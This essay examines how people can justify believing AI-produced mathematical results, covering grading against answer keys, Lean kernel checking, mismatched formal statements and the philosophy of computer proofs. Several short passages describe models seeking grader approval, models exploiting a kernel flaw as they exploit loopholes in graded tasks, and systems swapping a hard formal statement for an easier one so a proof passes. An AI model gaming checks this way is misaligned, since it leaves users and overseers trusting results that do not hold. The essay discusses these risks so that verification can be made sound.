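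Answers that a program can grade are a better basis for training if the answer key is right. Ansari and colleagues point out that a faulty key penalizes correct reasoning and rewards mistakes. A model that learned to match such keys would score better but become less reliable.

Astra's behaviour in the physics test is some evidence against the pessimistic view. When the researchers showed it the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it could most easily have pleased them by finding a mistake in its own work. Instead, it correctly disagreed with them, which suggests that, at least for this kind of problem, it was not just telling the graders what they expected to hear. But experts could check these calculations line by line, so the episode does not show what Astra would do when experts can't check its work.

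Poor results on open-ended work may have causes other than approval-seeking. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that such work requires testing promising ideas, backtracking and trying unusual approaches, often without a clear sign of success. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that people can verify and on open-ended ones. If they are right, each new record on checkable problems makes the overall score a worse guide to performance on open-ended work, whatever the cause of the gap.

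Researchers can use Wen and colleagues' method to investigate the cause. They can give graders questions that are too hard for them but that somebody else has answered, and check whether accuracy falls while approval stays high. This would show how a model behaves when its graders can't reliably judge its answers, but not how it behaves when nobody can.

Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics, mentions a new quantum gravity proposal, developed with Astra, that neither experiment nor machine can verify. Astra's record could still justify a physicist in believing many of the proposal's individual calculations, if they resemble the 50 problems, but not in believing that the proposal is true, because nobody has been able to count how often proposals of that kind are true.

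## A proof found by AI and checked by machine

A computer program can check every step of a mathematical proof, even if nobody knew beforehand whether the theorem was true. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, and a checking program accepted a version of the proof a day later. Because of that check, people can believe the result without relying on how often the models are right.

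### What the models proved

The conjecture, by the mathematician Christopher Sogge, is about how waves focus. Waves can become very concentrated, as ripples do when they all reach the same point at once. According to the conjecture, such extreme focusing cannot last, so a wave is usually much less concentrated than at its peak.

Mathematicians proved this in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's models later proved it in every dimension. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that the key was a new differential equation constructed for the proof. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a shape can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case of that conjecture only in 2025.

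The models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. OpenAI's announcement of 26 October, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that researchers still have to turn into understanding.

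### How a proof checker works

A Lean proof has two parts, a formal statement of the theorem and a series of steps that lead to it. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 with an operation S, which means "the next number", so 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 applies these rules one at a time:

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

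The first two steps use the second rule, the third uses the first rule, and the last is the definition of 4. A proof that 2 + 2 = 5 would need a step that no rule allows, so Lean would reject it.

A proof can also cover infinitely many cases, which no number of tested examples can do. To show that 0 + n = n for every n, we start with 0 + 0 = 0, which follows from the first rule. Then we show that if the claim holds for some number m, it also holds for the next number, S(m), because 0 + S(m) = S(0 + m) = S(m). The claim therefore holds for 1, 2 and every later number.

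Every Lean proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it, has to pass through the kernel, the small program in Lean that applies the basic rules. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. No human reader can follow such a proof, but the kernel has checked all of it.

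### A poor proposer with a good checker

The relevant process is now "a model proposes a proof and the kernel accepts it", which can be far more reliable than "a model answers". Let p be the share of proposed proofs that are valid, a the share of valid proofs that the checker accepts, and b the share of invalid proofs that it accepts. Then

P(valid | accepted) = p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's proposed proofs is valid, and the checker accepts every valid proof and one in a million invalid ones. Out of a million proposals, it accepts 1,000 valid proofs and about one invalid proof. An accepted proof is then valid 99.9% of the time, even though the model is wrong 99.9% of the time. Kleppmann (2025) also argues in *Prediction* that when an AI system has to prove a program correct, invented steps do little harm, because the checker rejects them and the system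 has to try again.

The method therefore works even for a model that usually fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and on 6 October 2026 released papers on 372 of them, or about 9%. That figure alone would give a user little reason to believe the model's next answer, but it hardly matters if the kernel has accepted a proof of that answer.

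Luck in finding the proof doesn't matter either. A model may come across a proof by trying steps at random, but the user's belief rests on the check, which could not easily have let a false answer pass. If Mathema had required a proof that the kernel accepted, her broken calculator's wrong answers would never have got through. The kernel also rejects a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, while testing with altered versions of a school problem can miss them.

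The kernel applies the same rules to proofs of easy theorems and famous conjectures, so its reliability does not fall as problems get harder. This removes much of the problem of answers that no grader can judge, because the kernel can check a proof without anyone already knowing whether the conjecture is true.

An accepted proof is much stronger evidence about a statement than a rejected one. If a model finds no proof that passes, the statement may be false, or it may be true but hard to prove.

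### The kernel and the axioms

A flaw in the kernel could cause it to accept a false theorem. The calculation above is too generous because it treats such mistakes as random. A flawed kernel will accept the same bad proof every time, and a model rewarded for accepted proofs may learn to exploit the flaw, just as models have learned to exploit loopholes in graded tasks. More attempts would then make a false acceptance more likely.

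The best protection against a flaw in the kernel is to recheck the proof with a second kernel written by other people, since it is unlikely to have the same flaw. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that includes files for rechecking its proofs in this way.

The release also avoids some simpler dangers. In Lean, a user can write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that this lets mathematicians assume an unproved claim and work out what would follow from it. The resulting theorem still depends on that claim, so a reader has to check that no "sorry" remains in the finished proof. The main files of the ten results contain no "sorry".

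Those files also rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which a proof may assume without proving. One of them lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty collection. Most mathematicians accept these axioms, but someone who added a false axiom could prove anything. Lee (2026) writes in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a checked proof establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used.

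### A true theorem about the wrong question

The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not express what the user wanted to know. Suppose a shop wants a proof that its program never charges a negative price. Someone calls the price p and the discount d, and writes in Lean that for all natural numbers p and d,

p − d ≥ 0

Lean accepts a very short proof, but the theorem is useless to the shop. Natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines p − d as 0 when d is larger than p, and the statement is true whatever the discounts are. The shop's program uses ordinary subtraction, so a customer with a $5 voucher for a $3 item gets a price of −$2. If the statement had used integers, which can be negative, it would have been false and Lean would have rejected any proof of it.

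*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a similar example from algebra. A textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so r is undefined. But Lean returns 0 as the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers, which makes r equal to 1. Lean therefore accepts the formula, with a correct proof about a number that the textbook never defined.

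The kernel checks whether the steps lead to the statement, but it cannot check whether the statement matches what the shop or the textbook's author meant. To notice the mismatch, a person or another program has to compare the question with Lean's definitions. If another AI system does this, the user must again judge an AI system by its record, though for a smaller task.

Checking a formal statement is often much easier than reading its proof. Fermat's last theorem has 13 million lines of proof, but the theorem fits in a sentence: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Leech and colleagues note that one of OpenAI's October results, about a function that governs the spacing of prime numbers, has a nine-line formal statement. The statement uses the function's definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so its writer had little room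 to change the meaning.

Other statements need more care because small details matter. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) defines the "three-sphere" as the points at distance 1 from the centre of a four-dimensional space. The same definition in three-dimensional space would give the ordinary surface of a ball, and therefore a different theorem, though someone who did not know the subject might expect three dimensions. A reader checking the statement of the local smoothing conjecture has to know how it measures the concentration of a wave.

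It helps to settle the statement before the search for a proof begins, because a system that writes both could replace a hard statement with an easier one and still get a proof accepted. *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026) describes AxiomProver, an AI system that puts the formal problem and the attempted proof in separate files, so a reader can examine the problem without the proof. Readers can also test a statement on simple cases. For example, a price of 3 and a discount of 5 would have exposed the shop's mistake.

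### How often translations go wrong

The error rate depends heavily on the system and the subject. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues reported that a language model translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle, another proof language. Models have improved greatly since then, but their translations still contain errors.

In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 checked items. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as translated, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had succeeded only with material already in Mathlib. The two judged only parts of the project, so their findings give no error rate for all 26 books, but they do show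 that Lean can accept a large body of work that experts consider badly wrong. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI systems.

Sometimes the original text is at fault. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes a test that uses 227 statements from university textbooks and counts a translation as correct only if it expresses the same claim as the original. Eighteen of the statements were false in their sources or had lost context when they were extracted. A faithful translation of a false statement has no proof, so a system that has to produce an accepted proof can succeed only by changing the statement.

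Translating proofs into Lean has become very fast, which makes checking the translations more urgent. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that translating a 145-page paper took about 36 hours. Armstrong co-wrote that paper and knows what its theorems should say, but readers of a mass release don't have that advantage. About 42% of the results in OpenAI's release of 6 October came with a complete Lean proof, but four days later, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

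Suppose Lean correctly accepts 1,000 theorems, but 50 of them have formal statements that don't match their titles. Someone who believes all 1,000 titles has excellent grounds for believing 950 of them. Some of the other 50 may also be true, but the proofs give no reason to think so. Believing titles on the basis of Lean's checks is at most as reliable as the translation between titles and formal statements, however good the kernel is.

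Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation, because some definitions make sense only if an unsolvable problem has a particular answer. Human mathematicians can't always tell either. This result rules out a translator that never fails, but it doesn't prevent people from checking one short statement.

### Guarantees narrower than they sound

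A formal statement can match its writer's intention exactly and still cover less than a reader assumes. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (code that other programs use). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents such proofs as a stronger defence than the usual search for bugs.

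The proofs started from fuzz tests, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 17 million that are just three bytes long. A proof covers every input in its range, including those that nobody would think to try.

But the proofs cover only 239 chosen entry points to the libraries and inputs smaller than 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also assume a simplified model of a particular kind of processor and operating system. They don't show that the libraries are secure, because an attacker could send a larger file or call a part of the code that the proofs leave out. They also don't show that the libraries produce correct output, since a library that turned every photograph black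 without crashing would still satisfy the property they prove.

The range of evaluation matters here too, but it is easier to determine. The theorem specifies which inputs it covers, so a user can check whether a 10 MB file is one of them. With the face classifiers, nobody could say exactly which photographs counted as similar.

Announcements in mathematics can also go beyond what Lean has checked. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the overall form of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, while the accompanying papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many. The check establishes that the conjecture is false, but readers still have to rely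 on the papers for the claim that there are infinitely many such spaces.

### The written proof is a separate claim

Mathematicians also want a proof they can read, so OpenAI publishes a written version with the Lean files. The written proof and the Lean proof can differ. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, although the original expression is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Lean's check confirmed the theorem but gave no support to the faulty argument.

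Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's September proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean version requires five. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in each version. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem. The Lean check therefore justifies believing the theorem, but a reader needs other evidence to believe each step of the paper.

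Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, describes a related disappointment in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. The main idea of another OpenAI proof was buried deep in the written version, and the Lean version, Yuen writes, "doesn't give me any understanding". His complaint is a good reason to want a better explanation, but not to doubt the theorem.

### Is belief in a computer's proof like belief in an experiment?

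Philosophers began to debate this long before AI systems could find proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a set of cases that was far too large to check by hand, so they used a computer.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians count as a proof. A mathematician can survey an ordinary proof, checking that each step follows, but nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. People accepted it because they believed that a suitable program would give a certain output only if the cases worked, and that a real machine had given that output. The second belief is about the result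 of an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem empirically, as they know results in physics.

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that others begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form. The difference is that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

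A language model that gives only an answer is much like Simon. A kernel is different, because other people can examine its rules, run it again, or write another one. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts how Georges Gonthier put the proof of the four-colour theorem into the proof language Rocq in 2005, in about 60,000 lines. Readers could then rely on a general checker that other mathematicians also used, instead of a program written for that one theorem. They still had to trust that a machine had run the checker properly, so Gonthier's work reduced the risk that Tymoczko described, but the proof still depended on a computer experiment.

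In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge disagreed with Tymoczko's conclusion. Burge uses "entitlement" for a kind of warrant that a person can have without being able to state it. In his view, people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. They need eyesight to read a theorem, but their eyesight is not part of what justifies believing it. Similarly, someone who follows a long proof relies on memory for the earlier lines, but few people would call the theorem empirical for that reason. Burge held that people can also be entitled to accept a computer's output, because it ultimately comes from human reason. A person might therefore know a theorem from a computer without depending on evidence about the world.

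Language models weaken the general presumption, because a user who knows that they invent answers has a reason to doubt any answer that comes from a model alone. The presumption is much safer for a theorem that a kernel has accepted, because people designed the kernel to reject invalid steps and it does so.

For a reliabilist, the belief is justified if the whole process is reliable and the user has no defeater, whether or not such knowledge is empirical. Both philosophers could also agree that evidence of a flaw in the kernel would be a reason to give up the belief.

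### Which questions a kernel can settle

This kind of checking works when people can state a question exactly and the answer follows from stated assumptions. Much of mathematics meets both conditions, as do many questions about software. Some answers are even easier to check. If a model gives two supposed factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them and compare the result.

Many physics questions meet the conditions only in part. Lean could check that a result follows from certain equations, but only observation can show that the equations describe the world. Answers to some mathematical questions also become public before anyone has a formal proof. On the day OpenAI announced the local smoothing proof, it also announced a proposed mathematical foundation for the theory of the forces inside atomic nuclei. According to 杨, Lean had checked the results in mathematics and computer science,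 but physicists were still examining the proposed foundation.

For the doctor's question, a kernel could check that a diagnosis follows from a list of symptoms and a set of medical rules, but not whether the patient has those symptoms, whether the rules are true, or whether the list leaves out the symptom that matters. The doctor would still have to judge these things herself, and they are what she is most likely to get wrong.
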